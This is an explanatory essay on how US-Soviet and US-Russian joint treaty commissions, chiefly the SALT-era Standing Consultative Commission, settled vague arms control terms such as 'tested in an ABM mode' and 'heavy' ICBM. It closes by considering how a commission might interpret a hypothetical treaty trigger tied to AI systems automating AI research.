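# How joint treaty commissions settle vague arms control terms, and whether one could define an AI research automation trigger

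## Vague treaty terms and the commissions that interpret them

Between 1972 and 2026 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, ran small standing committees alongside their nuclear arms treaties to work out what the wording meant in practice. The last treaty with such a committee, New START, capped both countries' long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026. The committees dealt with an old problem in diplomacy, in which two rivals sign a clause but understand its key words differently. The difference causes no trouble until one of them builds or tests something that the clause covers under one reading but not the other.

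One example is the phrase "in an ABM mode" in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty allowed each country to defend only two small areas (later one) against incoming strategic missiles. The negotiators worried that someone might get around this limit by upgrading ordinary anti-aircraft equipment. So in Article VI both countries promised not to give other missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, and not to test them "in an ABM mode". Article II also uses the phrase in its definition of an ABM component. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* contains no definition of the phrase.

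One side might run an anti-aircraft radar during a ballistic missile test and call it range safety, while the other calls it a test in an ABM mode. Both could cite Article VI. A similar dispute arose within a few years over the radar of the Soviet SA-5 air defence system. In the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner, listed it among the four most important American complaints. When a term is ambiguous, a state can do what it honestly thinks the text permits and still appear to be cheating. *On compliance*, by the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, treats such ambiguity as one of the ordinary causes of non-compliance.

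### Why negotiators leave terms vague

The ABM negotiators could be exact when they agreed. They defined a radar's "potential" as its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, and set the key threshold at three million. They required the centres of the two defended areas to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. Both figures appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). An agreed statement is a text, accepted by both parties, on what a provision means or how it applies.

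The US and Soviet negotiators left the phrase "tested in an ABM mode" in the treaty without agreeing on what it meant. In April 1972 the US delegation told the Soviets that the two sides should share an understanding of the phrase, and gave examples of events that would count, such as flight-testing an interceptor against a target that flies like a strategic missile. The two sides did not agree on a text, and the American list went into the record as a unilateral statement, which declares one party's own reading and does not bind the other.

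Secrecy also makes it harder to agree on definitions. During the same talks, the Americans listed what they took to be the existing ABM test ranges, with White Sands and Kwajalein on the US side and Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, on the Soviet side. The Soviet delegation replied that the sides had a common understanding of what a test range was, and that "national means" permitted each to identify the other's. (National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors.) Graybeal later told the senators that the Soviets regarded secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving any of it up. The Americans had secrets to protect too, since a very precise definition of a forbidden radar test would reveal roughly what US sensors could detect.

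Sometimes negotiators don't know what a treaty term will have to cover. The ABM negotiators expected that defences based on "other physical principles" would eventually appear but could not describe them, so they agreed to discuss specific limits when that happened. SALT II, a 1979 treaty on offensive weapons that the United States never ratified, would count future aircraft as heavy bombers if they could do a heavy bomber's job in a manner similar or superior to the current ones. The parties' commission was to agree on the criteria for this later and then apply them case by case. Graybeal reported that the task had already run into difficulty inside the US government before anyone had tried to negotiate criteria with the Soviets.

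### What a joint commission is

A joint commission is a standing body in which a treaty's parties meet regularly to handle implementation, unclear terms and compliance questions. It makes decisions only when the parties agree. The idea came up in 1969, in the first session of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). According to *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), a short summary from the CIA's files, both sides thought a permanent body would be useful because problems would "inevitably arise" under any agreement.

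Unlike a court, such a body has no neutral members. The commissioners are officials who follow instructions from their governments, which on the American side the president approved. The delegations take turns in the chair, and neither side can be outvoted. A party can, however, force a meeting. Under the 1991 START Treaty, a government that received a request had 14 days to respond. The American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* explains that the duty to attend makes it harder to avoid a subject the other side cares about.

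Requiring parties to meet does not guarantee that they will resolve their dispute. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the parties to meet in its Special Verification Commission if either asked. *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (Arms Control Law, 2016) noted that the United States had asked for a meeting that year. The treaty ended in 2019 with the dispute unresolved.

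Joint commissions also differ from inspectorates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and its governing board can find a state in breach. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* cites its findings against Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993. No joint commission has that power. Inspectors under the INF Treaty carried out more than 200 inspections in the summer and autumn of 1988, while the treaty's commission was still negotiating its own rules of procedure. They gathered facts, but national political leaders judged compliance, according to a history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists' site.

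A joint commission most resembles an open-ended negotiation. Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner in 1979, described his job to senators as "a continuous process of negotiations for an unlimited period of time", though these negotiations were about implementing existing agreements. He also thought privacy contributed a lot to whatever success the commission had. Under the early rules, neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Later commissions also kept their discussions confidential, but their written agreements were open unless the parties decided otherwise.

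Four of these bodies matter most for the US-Soviet and US-Russian record.

| Commission | Treaty | Years | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) | ABM Treaty and the SALT agreements | 1972–2002 | Both governments agree |
| Special Verification Commission (SVC) | INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Both governments agree |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) | START Treaty | 1991–2009 | All parties consent; 30 days' silence normally counts as consent |
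| Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) | New START | 2010–2026 | Both governments agree |

The SCC's closing date is the date the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* gives as 13 June 2002. The JCIC's unusual rule on silence dates from after the Soviet break-up, when START I had five parties instead of two. Under this rule, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, the United States and at least one other party could sign an agreement and send it to the rest. A party that objected within 30 days was not bound, but one that neither accepted nor objected in that time was treated as having consented, unless a signatory had exempted the agreement from the rule.

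Most of what these bodies produce is routine. The BCC's first two joint statements, both dated 8 April 2011 in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Treaty text* (2010), covered the arrival time of inspection teams and the equipment for taking photographs.

### Interpretation and amendment

Interpretation settles what an existing treaty term means, while amendment changes the obligations themselves. Under Article XIV of the ABM Treaty, an agreed amendment took effect only through the same process as the treaty itself, which in the United States included Senate approval. The original treaty was signed on 26 May 1972 and took effect on 3 October. An agreed interpretation of an existing term does not have to go through that process.

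The legal basis for this is the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Under Article 31, a reader starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Under paragraph 3, the reader must also consider, together with the context, any later agreement between the parties on how to interpret or apply the treaty (subparagraph (a)) and any later practice in applying it that establishes their agreement on its meaning (subparagraph (b)). The United States has never ratified the convention, but these rules also apply as customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

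In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts separate from the joint treaty commissions, finished thirteen conclusions on how later agreements between the parties affect a treaty's interpretation. The Commission's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* pairs them with commentaries, and a UN General Assembly resolution of the same name (2019) reproduces them in an annex. Under the conclusions, a later agreement is an "authentic" means of interpretation because it is objective evidence of what the parties understand the treaty to mean. It can narrow or widen the range of possible readings. It can take a variety of forms and need not be legally binding to count.

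The experts also considered decisions at meetings where parties review or implement a treaty. Such a decision counts if it expresses agreement in substance on the treaty's interpretation, however it was adopted. They had large conferences of states in mind, but a session of a joint commission seems to fit the description.

If the parties merely agree to stop applying a clause for a while, or settle on a practical arrangement to get past a problem, that does not count as interpreting the clause, because they have taken no position on what it means. This constrains diplomats, who often prefer such arrangements. An agreement also carries more weight when it is clear and specific, so replacing one vague phrase with another achieves little.

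Conclusion 7 limits how far parties can go in interpreting a treaty. It presumes that when they agree on something in applying the treaty, they mean to interpret it, not to amend it. The experts added that amending a treaty through practice alone is not generally recognized. The conclusions give no test for when an agreed reading goes so far that it amounts to an amendment, and a court is unlikely to rule on that between two nuclear powers. In practice, the limit tends to depend on whether a legislature objects.

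When the Obama administration sent New START to the Senate, its Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation said in *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010) that the new commission could "in no way" alter substantive rights and obligations. The two governments could negotiate an amendment there, but it would still need the Senate's consent. Article XV in NTI's copy of the *New START Treaty* did let the commission agree on changes to the treaty's protocol, the long technical text attached to it, without the amendment procedure, provided they didn't affect substantive rights and obligations. START had a similar arrangement. Such changes go beyond interpretation because they alter the text, but the parties consented to this method when they ratified the treaty.

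New START also gave the commission a more purely interpretive role. Either party could raise the question of a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" with the commission, which could then resolve whether and how the existing provisions applied.

### A trigger for AI research automation

AI research automation means AI systems doing work in AI research and development that people used to do. A qualitative trigger is a treaty clause that imposes duties once a condition is met, with the condition described in words rather than numbers. A treaty might provide, for example, that certain obligations start when "AI systems perform most of the work of AI research", though no treaty contains a trigger of this kind.

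Negotiators could easily end up with a phrase like that, for much the same reasons as in 1972. They might fail to agree on a threshold, developers would not want to reveal how their research works, and nobody could predict what AI research will consist of five years after signature.

Parties could dispute almost any word in the sentence. "Most" might refer to hours worked, tasks finished or money spent. If a person chooses the question and checks the answer, and an AI system does everything in between, it is unclear which of them performed the work. "AI research" may or may not include designing the chips. The sentence also doesn't specify whether the condition applies to one company, one country or the whole world, or how anyone would measure these things. The closest arms control precedent is probably the SALT II bomber clause, which also depended on whether a future machine could do a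 known job as well as the people or machines that did it before.

Suppose such a treaty existed and its joint commission agreed that "most" meant more than half of the research hours at any single developer. This would count as interpretation, because the parties would be defining a word already in the treaty. Conclusion 8 might also help them, since later agreements can be evidence that the parties intended a term's meaning to evolve, and "AI research" is an obvious candidate. If the commission instead agreed that the duties should also begin once AI systems do most of the work in chip factories, that would be an amendment, because "AI research" does not include running a factory.

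The hard cases fall between these. Suppose the commission agreed that AI systems "perform" work even when a person approves every step. The ordinary meaning of "perform" allows this reading, but it could make the treaty's duties apply years earlier. A parliament that understood the clause differently when it ratified the treaty might reasonably object that it had consented to something else.

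## The SALT commission's first cases, 1972 to 1979

The SCC, the first of these commissions, served the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, both of which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. The Interim Agreement was a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range offensive missiles. By July 1979 the Americans had raised eight compliance questions in the commission and the Soviets six. The State Department wrote up all fourteen that month, and the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations reprinted the account with the transcript of its September hearing, at which Buchheim and Graybeal testified. The account and the transcript are both American, so they give the Soviet arguments secondhand.

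### How the commission worked

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty required the two sides to use the commission to consider compliance questions "and related situations which may be considered ambiguous", exchange information voluntarily, deal with unintended interference with each other's national technical means, and agree on procedures for dismantling ABM equipment. They could also discuss changes in the strategic situation, amendments and further limits on arms.

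The word "ambiguous" let a government ask about odd conduct without alleging a violation. A Defense Department paper attached to Connor's 1976 White House memorandum, *SALT Compliance*, described this wording as the legal basis for raising issues when nobody could demonstrate a Soviet violation. The department also conceded that so much official talk of ambiguity may have confused the public.

A memorandum of December 1972 required at least two sessions a year, and either commissioner could call an extra one. According to the CIA's chronology, sessions in the first three years lasted from just over two weeks to eleven weeks. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. Compliance disputes took up only a small part of their time. Buchheim told the senators that the Soviets insisted on a roughly equal number of complaints from each side, and would find something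 to ask the Americans if Soviet activities were getting too much attention.

The eighth of the commission's regulations, in force from May 1973, barred either side from publishing the proceedings without the other's consent. Graybeal called it very controversial. The U.S. SALT Delegation's memorandum of conversation *Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) records that the Soviets offered to accept the rule if the Americans gave way on the title and labelling of the draft. Graybeal replied that he had no latitude, and after forty minutes both sides went back to their delegations.

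Both American commissioners later defended the rule. Graybeal argued that it let officials discuss a suspicious activity without outsiders immediately deciding that the agreements were failing. Buchheim said the Soviets tolerated almost any language in private, including the word "cheating," but reacted badly to the same charge in public.

The drawback was that the public could not check the results. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that people tend to believe a specific charge when officials answer it only with a general assurance that the commission has dealt with everything. The Defense Department paper had already acknowledged that sharing the facts with only a few people may have fed rumours and been "somewhat self-defeating". A 1983 newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, still described the details of the commission's successes as secret.

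In practice the rule was somewhat flexible. Six congressional committees received a record of any understanding the commission reached. Graybeal said the negotiating record made clear that neither commissioner could veto a US government decision to publish. The State Department published a compliance paper in February 1978, and the Soviets objected the following month. Graybeal preferred to keep talks private while they were under way and reconsider publication afterwards. That seems sensible, since candour matters most during the talks.

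On the American side, the president decided what to raise. Intelligence analysts compared Soviet activities with the terms of the agreements, and an interagency working group judged whether they presented a compliance question. Serious or contested cases went to a more senior panel and sometimes to the National Security Council. In a briefing in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kissinger (1975) noted that the Americans had just raised four issues at a special session in Geneva. President Ford then spent nearly an hour on SALT compliance with his senior officials, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1975).

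Muskie asked whether any guidelines governed these choices. Buchheim offered some common-sense limits. The Americans should not expose intelligence sources, raise trivia or spend more intelligence effort than a subject was worth, and every question had to relate to a term in an existing agreement. He thought the decisions were otherwise ad hoc, and probably should be. Senator John Glenn worried that a president who had just campaigned for a treaty would be slow to report violations of it. Graybeal disagreed because he thought an unanswered suspicion would do the treaty more damage.

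### Silos, shelters and a test range

Article I of the Interim Agreement banned the two countries from starting to build additional fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. In 1973 the Americans saw silos of a new design under construction at Soviet launch sites. If these were for missiles, the Soviets were breaking the agreement. President Nixon raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that June, and the Soviet government answered that the silos were launch-control facilities, the protected posts from which crews fire missiles stored elsewhere.

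The Americans came to think this was probably true, but they still worried. According to the paper that Connor passed on, the Soviets might later convert the control silos to hold missiles, and there could eventually be about 150 such silos if the building pattern spread to the whole Soviet ICBM force. The Americans took the issue to the SCC in early 1975. A year later they had still not found any feature of the silos that clearly ruled out conversion, and the Soviets had not agreed to add one. In early 1977, after further talks and another review of the intelligence, the United States closed the discussion on the basis that the silos were serving as launch-control facilities.

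Better information ended the case after about four years, but the two sides did not agree on whether a silo counts as a launcher if it could become one, or only if it works as one now. SALT II later gave a partial answer. Under the text reproduced in FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), once a country has developed and tested a launcher for ICBMs, all launchers of that type count as ICBM launchers.

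The Soviets objected to the shelters that the United States put over its missile silos during building work, through diplomatic channels in 1973 and in the SCC in January 1975. Article V of the Interim Agreement prohibited "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification by national technical means, but neither side had to change its current construction practices. Since 1962 the United States had covered Minuteman missile silos with shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to protect the work from the weather. From 1973 it used prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, though the 1976 Defense Department paper dates the new design to 1972. Between four and twelve were up at any time, for ten days to four weeks each.

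The argument was largely about the word "deliberate". The Americans said they needed the shelters for curing concrete and welding, so they were not hiding anything on purpose. The Soviets replied that the shelters did hide the work, which could be classed as deliberate concealment. In early 1977 the two sides confirmed a shared view that neither should use silo shelters that impeded verification, and the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviets complained that the smaller shelters still impeded verification.

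In November 1978, during the SALT II talks, the Soviets complained about the shelters again, this time because the covers made it harder to tell launchers for single-warhead Minuteman missiles from those for the multiple-warhead version. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979. SALT II then banned any shelter over an ICBM silo that impedes verification, in addition to the general ban on deliberate concealment. The shelter ban left out the word "deliberate", so a future dispute would be about what the other side's satellites could see, not anyone's motives. Graybeal considered the complaint about the shelters the only real and legitimate one the Soviets had brought.

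The Kamchatka case ended in an agreement on the term "test ranges". Article IV of the ABM Treaty exempted test equipment from the deployment limits if it was within "current or additionally agreed test ranges". The American list of test ranges from 1972 had left out Kamchatka, the peninsula where Soviet test missiles landed, and in October 1975 the Soviets installed a new ABM radar there.

Graybeal raised the radar on 8 December 1975, between sessions. The Soviets replied on 19 December that a range with radar instruments already existed on Kamchatka when the two countries signed the treaty, and that they were prepared to treat it as a current test range. This argument had some merit, since an older type of ABM radar was already there. The Americans did not think the new radar's location was strategically significant, but they wanted the record to be accurate. By 1979 the Soviets had acknowledged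 that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were their only ABM test ranges, and the two sides had reached an agreement in the SCC clarifying how a party could establish another. This was clearly more precise than the vague Soviet reply of 1972, and the low stakes probably helped the two sides reach it.

Some smaller cases ended without any work on definitions. The Soviets questioned a detail in the dismantling of an unfinished American ABM site at Malmstrom, Montana, and apparently dropped the matter after seeing before-and-after photographs. In 1977 the Americans complained about a large net over a Soviet test silo. The Soviets denied that the Interim Agreement applied but later removed the net. The SA-5 radar activity also stopped soon after the Americans raised it.

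The Soviets were more persistent about 177 old Atlas and Titan I launchers that the United States had deactivated by 1966. Private owners or local governments held most of them by then, and Graybeal suggested that Soviet officials could look up the sales in county records. He thought the Soviets had raised the subject partly to balance American complaints with their own. SALT II eventually excluded all 177 from its limits.

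### The dismantling procedures

The commission did its most detailed drafting to fill a gap in the Interim Agreement. The agreement's protocol allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missile launchers on submarines, but any launcher above the first 740 had to replace an older one, which the Soviets would dismantle or destroy "under agreed procedures". No such procedures existed in 1972, so the SCC had to write them and decide what dismantling a missile silo meant.

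The American commissioner had limited freedom to negotiate. The National Security Council's *Instructions for U.S. Commissioner, SALT Standing Consultative Commission, Geneva, April 2, 1974* (1974) directed him to give priority to destroying part of the launch pad at surface sites and the headworks, or top structure, at silos. He could concede some other points, and on a few he had to ask Washington again if the Soviets had not agreed after several weeks. The instructions arrived late. Two aides had warned Kissinger that the session had been running for over two weeks and the Soviets were ready to talk substance, but the US representative still had no instructions.

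The same aides recommended dropping an earlier demand that the Soviets destroy their underground control bunkers. They wrote that destroying the bunkers would cost the Soviets a good deal but would not increase the time needed to bring a site back into use. Reactivation time became the main test in the final text.

The minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) record that the two commissioners met at 11 on the night of 18 June, after the Soviets had heard from Moscow, and settled the last point in the talks, which was where each country could scrap its submarines. They initialed the documents after two in the morning. Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed the procedures on 3 July, about thirteen months after the commission's first session.

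The text begins with general aims. Dismantling had to make a launcher unusable, the other side had to be able to detect any attempt to reactivate it, and reactivation could not be substantially quicker than building a new launcher. Under the detailed steps that follow, the owner of a silo had to remove the missiles, warheads and launch equipment, then dismantle or destroy the doors, door rails, exhaust ducts, launch tubes and headworks. The owner also had to leave the hole open for six months before filling it with earth, presumably so that satellites could see it.

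Dismantling had to begin by the time the replacement submarine started sea trials, which the procedures defined as the day it first operated under its own power away from the port where it was built or fitted out. The owner then had four months to finish dismantling a land-based launcher, or six months for an old submarine. Each side reported its progress twice a year. The commission could amend the procedures itself.

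Graybeal estimated that the United States got about 80 percent of what it had first asked for. It helped that the Interim Agreement had expressly called for procedures, so neither side could object that the commission was exceeding its role. The parties could also base the rules on a physical quantity, the time needed to repair a stripped silo, which engineers on both sides could estimate.

By early 1976 the Soviets had 51 replaced launchers to dismantle, and they missed the deadline for 41 of them. The Americans decided to raise this, but the Soviets admitted it first. They gave technical reasons, predicted that they would finish by 1 June, and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers start sea trials until then. According to the State Department's record, the Soviets met both conditions. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson claimed that they had falsely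 reported finishing in June and did not finish until October. Graybeal told the senators that the Soviets "did eventually" get back on schedule, and the declassified transcript does not show which account is correct.

Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the SCC's procedures, and the only violation he knew of. Raymond McCrory of the CIA said it did not violate the Interim Agreement, which limited the number of operational launchers, and that there was no evidence the Soviets had exceeded that number. The four-month deadline appeared only in the procedures.

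Muskie asked whether the procedures in effect defined what the treaty required, so that breaking them was at least a technical breach. McCrory said he was not a lawyer. Graybeal answered that the procedures were as legally binding as any other international agreement and that the Soviets had failed to comply with them. But the procedures implemented the SALT I agreements without adding new limits, so the executive branch had sent them to Congress for information and had not asked for the Senate's consent. Graybeal said again that the procedures were meant to prevent a launcher from firing a missile, and he did not believe the Soviets had had too many working launchers.

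Muskie arguably read the text more accurately. If the protocol required dismantling under agreed procedures, a launcher that missed the procedures' deadline also did not meet the protocol. Graybeal's answer works better as a judgment of how serious the breach was. The exchange is relevant to any commission that has to fill in the details of a treaty term. The SCC had written rules that bound both governments without a ratification vote, but American officials could not say whether breaking those rules also broke the underlying agreement.

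### Two failures of definition

The commission had less success with the word "heavy". Article II of the Interim Agreement (The World and Japan Database, 1972) barred the parties from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones. The negotiators had not agreed on a dividing line. The Americans wanted to define it numerically, but the Soviets refused.

On 26 May 1972, the last day of the talks, the US delegation made a unilateral statement that it would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service. This was the Soviet SS-11, at roughly 70 cubic metres. The Soviets made clear that they did not agree.

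The Soviets began testing a new missile, the SS-19, in April 1973. Its volume was about 50 percent greater than the SS-11's. Graybeal believed the Soviets had known its size during the negotiations and had rejected the American definition for that reason. After analysts had worked out the missile's volume and officials had argued over how to proceed, the United States took the matter to the SCC in early 1975. The Soviets replied that the Interim Agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the two sides had dealt with the question in 1972.

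In April 1975 the commissioners set the subject aside because the SALT II delegations were already negotiating over it. Graybeal approved, since a country that negotiates the same issue in two places is likely to "buy the same horse twice". The Defense Department did not call the SS-19 a violation, but suggested in its 1976 paper that "circumvention" might be a proper term. Article II would mean nothing if the Soviets could keep enlarging their light missiles until they were almost as big as the heavy ones.

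SALT II supplied a definition in 1979. An ICBM was heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed when the treaty was signed. (Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads, the devices that release them and any decoys.) The heaviest light ICBM was by then the SS-19. After seven years the Americans had a clear definition, but it counted the missile they had objected to as light. Glenn complained that the Soviets had still not confirmed the SS-19's weights, and Graybeal warned the senators not to take silence for agreement.

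SALT II's clause on future heavy bombers created another problem of the same kind. The negotiators had handled existing aircraft well enough. They named two types of heavy bomber on each side and made an exception for the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft. They also gave the Soviets six months to alter 31 tanker aircraft to give them "functionally related observable differences" from bombers. These were features, visible to the other side's national technical means, that showed whether an aircraft could perform a bomber's mission.

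For future aircraft, the FAS text provides only that the parties "shall" agree on the criteria in the SCC. SALT II never entered into force, so the commission never had to apply those criteria, and its record contains no successful example of the kind of comparison an AI research automation trigger would need.

Graybeal wanted commissioners to advise treaty negotiators on draft language, partly so that the negotiators would resolve problems themselves and not "solve" them by promising that something was "to be worked out in the SCC". He thought SALT II had given the commission its proper role, but the bomber clause looks like a counterexample, given the trouble he had just described with its criteria.

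He argued against defining every term exactly, because exact limits could invite the other side to design around them and the loose term "deliberate concealment measures" left the Americans better placed to challenge Soviet conduct. But he insisted that the parties must agree on what they are limiting. The two sides could work out what to do about particular shelters while leaving "deliberate concealment" loose, but they left "heavy" undefined because they disagreed about which missiles it should cover, and the commission could not settle that disagreement.

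### What ended each case

In most of the cases that ended fastest, a government changed what it was doing. The text of SALT II settled three long-running disputes, but the treaty never entered into force.

| What settled it | Case | Term or rule at issue | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Launch-control silos | "Launchers" | 1973–1977 | Americans accepted the Soviet explanation |
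| Information | Malmstrom ABM site | Dismantling procedures | Mid-1970s | Photographs apparently satisfied the Soviets |
| Changed conduct | SA-5 radar | "Tested in an ABM mode" | 1975 | The activity stopped |
| Changed conduct | 41 launchers dismantled late | Four-month deadline | 1976 | Soviets caught up |
| Changed conduct | Net over a test silo | "Deliberate concealment measures" | From 1977 | Soviets removed the net |
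| Agreed text | Dismantling of old launchers | "Agreed procedures" | 1973–1974 | SCC wrote detailed rules |
| Agreed text | Kamchatka radar | "Current" test ranges | 1975 to 1979 at the latest | Two Soviet ranges acknowledged, rule for new ones clarified |
| New treaty, after changed conduct | Minuteman shelters | "Deliberate concealment measures" | 1973–1979 | Americans dropped the shelters and SALT II banned those that impede verification |
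| New treaty | Atlas and Titan I launchers | Dismantling procedures | 1975–1979 | SALT II excluded them |
| New treaty | SS-19 | "Heavy" ICBM | 1972–1979 | SALT II set the limit at the SS-19's weight |
| Nothing | Future heavy bombers | "Similar or superior" to current ones | From 1979 | SALT II never took effect |

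## How "tested in an ABM mode" got a working definition

The Soviets stopped the SA-5 radar activity soon after the Americans complained, but the two countries still had no agreed definition of "tested in an ABM mode". They kept working on one in the SCC, and the two commissioners initialled it on 1 November 1978. This is probably the best example in the US-Soviet record of a joint commission making a vague phrase usable without renegotiating the treaty.

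### Why the phrase mattered

The ABM Treaty used the phrase in Article II to classify equipment, as well as in the Article VI ban. It defined an ABM interceptor as a missile built and deployed for an ABM role, "or of a type tested in an ABM ...". The definition of an ABM radar used the same wording.

Because of the words "of a type", if one radar took part in an ABM test, every radar of that type became an ABM radar, which the treaty allowed only at test ranges and in the small permitted defence areas. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating*, a paper by critics of Soviet conduct, put the number of SA-5 missiles around Soviet cities in the thousands. A few tests at one range could therefore, in principle, have left much of the Soviet air defence network in breach of the treaty.

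The American unilateral statement of 7 April 1972 was an attempt to deal with this in advance. As the Federation of American Scientists' collection records, the US delegation wanted to leave both countries free to test ABM equipment, and to test other equipment for other purposes. It then listed events that would count as testing in an ABM mode:

- A launcher would count if it launched an ABM interceptor.
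- A missile would count if it flew against a target that behaved like a strategic missile, flew in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range, or climbed too high for the targets that air defences are meant to hit.
- A radar would count if it took measurements of such a target during re-entry, the last part of its flight, or took measurements in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range.

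The American delegation exempted radars used for purposes such as range safety (keeping a test area safe) or instrumentation (recording how a weapon performs). The Soviets never accepted the list, but on 5 May, in a separate exchange about test ranges, they declared that the treaty did not limit the use of non-ABM radars for either purpose. The exemption was therefore the part of the American position that both sides had endorsed.

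### The SA-5 radar

While observing Soviet missile tests in 1973 and 1974, the Americans came to believe that a radar from the SA-5 air defense system was tracking strategic missiles in flight. There were signs that it tracked them during re-entry into an ABM test range. The State Department's 1979 account, reprinted by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, lists several possible explanations. The Soviets might have wanted precise measurements of their own missiles. They might also have been upgrading the SA-5 to stop strategic missiles, or collecting data for a new ABM system or for a system that could defend against both aircraft and missiles.

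The State Department did not think the SA-5 was close to having an ABM capability. The Soviets would have needed much more testing, of a significantly different kind, and extensive changes to other parts of the system that American sensors would have detected. Those changes had not happened. But the activity was ambiguous even under the Americans' own criteria of 1972. A radar that measured a re-entering missile counted as tested in an ABM mode unless it was there for instrumentation. Whether the radar was exempt therefore depended on why the Soviets had switched it on, which a satellite could not show.

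Graybeal, the US commissioner at the time, ranked this as the most important of the eight American complaints for US security, but the Americans were slow to raise it. He told the senators that there had been good reasons for the delay, though the declassified transcript does not give them. He also compared the decision to chess, saying that the government had to think several moves ahead and look at its own programmes before making a complaint.

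After the Americans raised the matter in 1975, the Soviets answered that they had not tested any air defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit the use of non-ABM radars for range safety or instrumentation. Graybeal, an American commissioner, recalled that the Soviets mentioned the American unilateral statement. Buchheim, who succeeded him, said they described their conduct in terms that fitted the American statements without referring to them. In both accounts, what the Americans had said helped the Soviets defend themselves, and Graybeal conceded that the 1972 statement "may have hurt us".

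Soon afterward, the Americans saw that the activity had stopped. That was what they most wanted, but neither side had given up its reading of the phrase, and the Soviets could have made the same argument if they had started again. The commission's official history mentions "useful discussions" in 1977 and 1978 about the meaning of certain treaty provisions, which presumably led to the definition.

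### The 1978 definition

The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI* (1978) has three sections, which cover test ranges, the phrase "tested in an ABM mode", and the use of air defence radars at test ranges.

The section on the phrase first limits it to tests after 26 May 1972, the day the two countries signed the treaty. It then sets a purpose test. Testing in an ABM mode is testing, at a test range or in a permitted deployment area, "for the purpose of determining the capabilities" of ABM equipment to counter strategic missiles in flight. On its own this would not have helped much with the SA-5, since the two sides disagreed about the purpose. Paragraph 4 therefore adds a list of events for each kind of component:

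- An interceptor counts if an ABM radar guided it while it intercepted a strategic missile, or if it left an ABM launcher and an ABM radar guided it.
- A launcher counts if it launched an ABM interceptor.
- A radar counts if it tracked a strategic missile and guided an ABM interceptor towards it, or if it tracked and guided an ABM interceptor. It also counts if it tracked a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor.

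An attempted interception counts whether or not it succeeds. A target missile counts as a strategic missile if it flies like one during the relevant part of the test, so a country cannot avoid the definition by shooting at specially made targets.

Each of these criteria refers to another ABM component. That works well when a country adds an unfamiliar radar to a known ABM system, because the known parts show that the radar is being tested in an ABM mode. It works less well when every part officially belongs to an air defence system. Paragraph 5 partly fills this gap by requiring the parties to consider Article VI's ban on giving other equipment the ability to counter strategic missiles, but it doesn't specify how much weight the ban should have.

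The definition also deliberately leaves open how to treat interceptors that could find their targets without an ABM radar, perhaps with a heat sensor. If either country built them, the parties would need "additional discussion and agreement" in the SCC before applying the phrase to them. This resembles the SALT II promise to agree on criteria for future bombers, but here the commission postponed only one kind of interceptor, and the rest of the definition could apply in the meantime.

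The definition excludes radars for early warning of missile attack, for tracking objects in space, and for use as national technical means, all of which may have to follow missiles in their ordinary work. These exclusions protected both American and Soviet equipment. In 1975 the Soviets had suggested that a large new American radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, was really an ABM radar. The United States used it for all three of the excluded purposes. In October 1978, weeks before the commissioners initialled the statement, the Soviets also questioned two new early warning radars in Massachusetts and California.

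Instrumentation radars are exempt too, but only if a country builds them for that purpose and uses them for nothing else. This improved on 1972 because the Soviets, who had built the SA-5 radar for air defence, could no longer claim the exemption by using it to record a missile test.

Any other type of radar can have a missile pass through its field of view without counting as "tested in an ABM mode", provided that the radar is doing its normal job, is not doing something that only an ABM radar does, and is not working with an ABM radar. Doubtful cases go back to the SCC, where the parties promised to "resolve them on a mutually acceptable basis", but this gave them no way to reach a decision if they disagreed.

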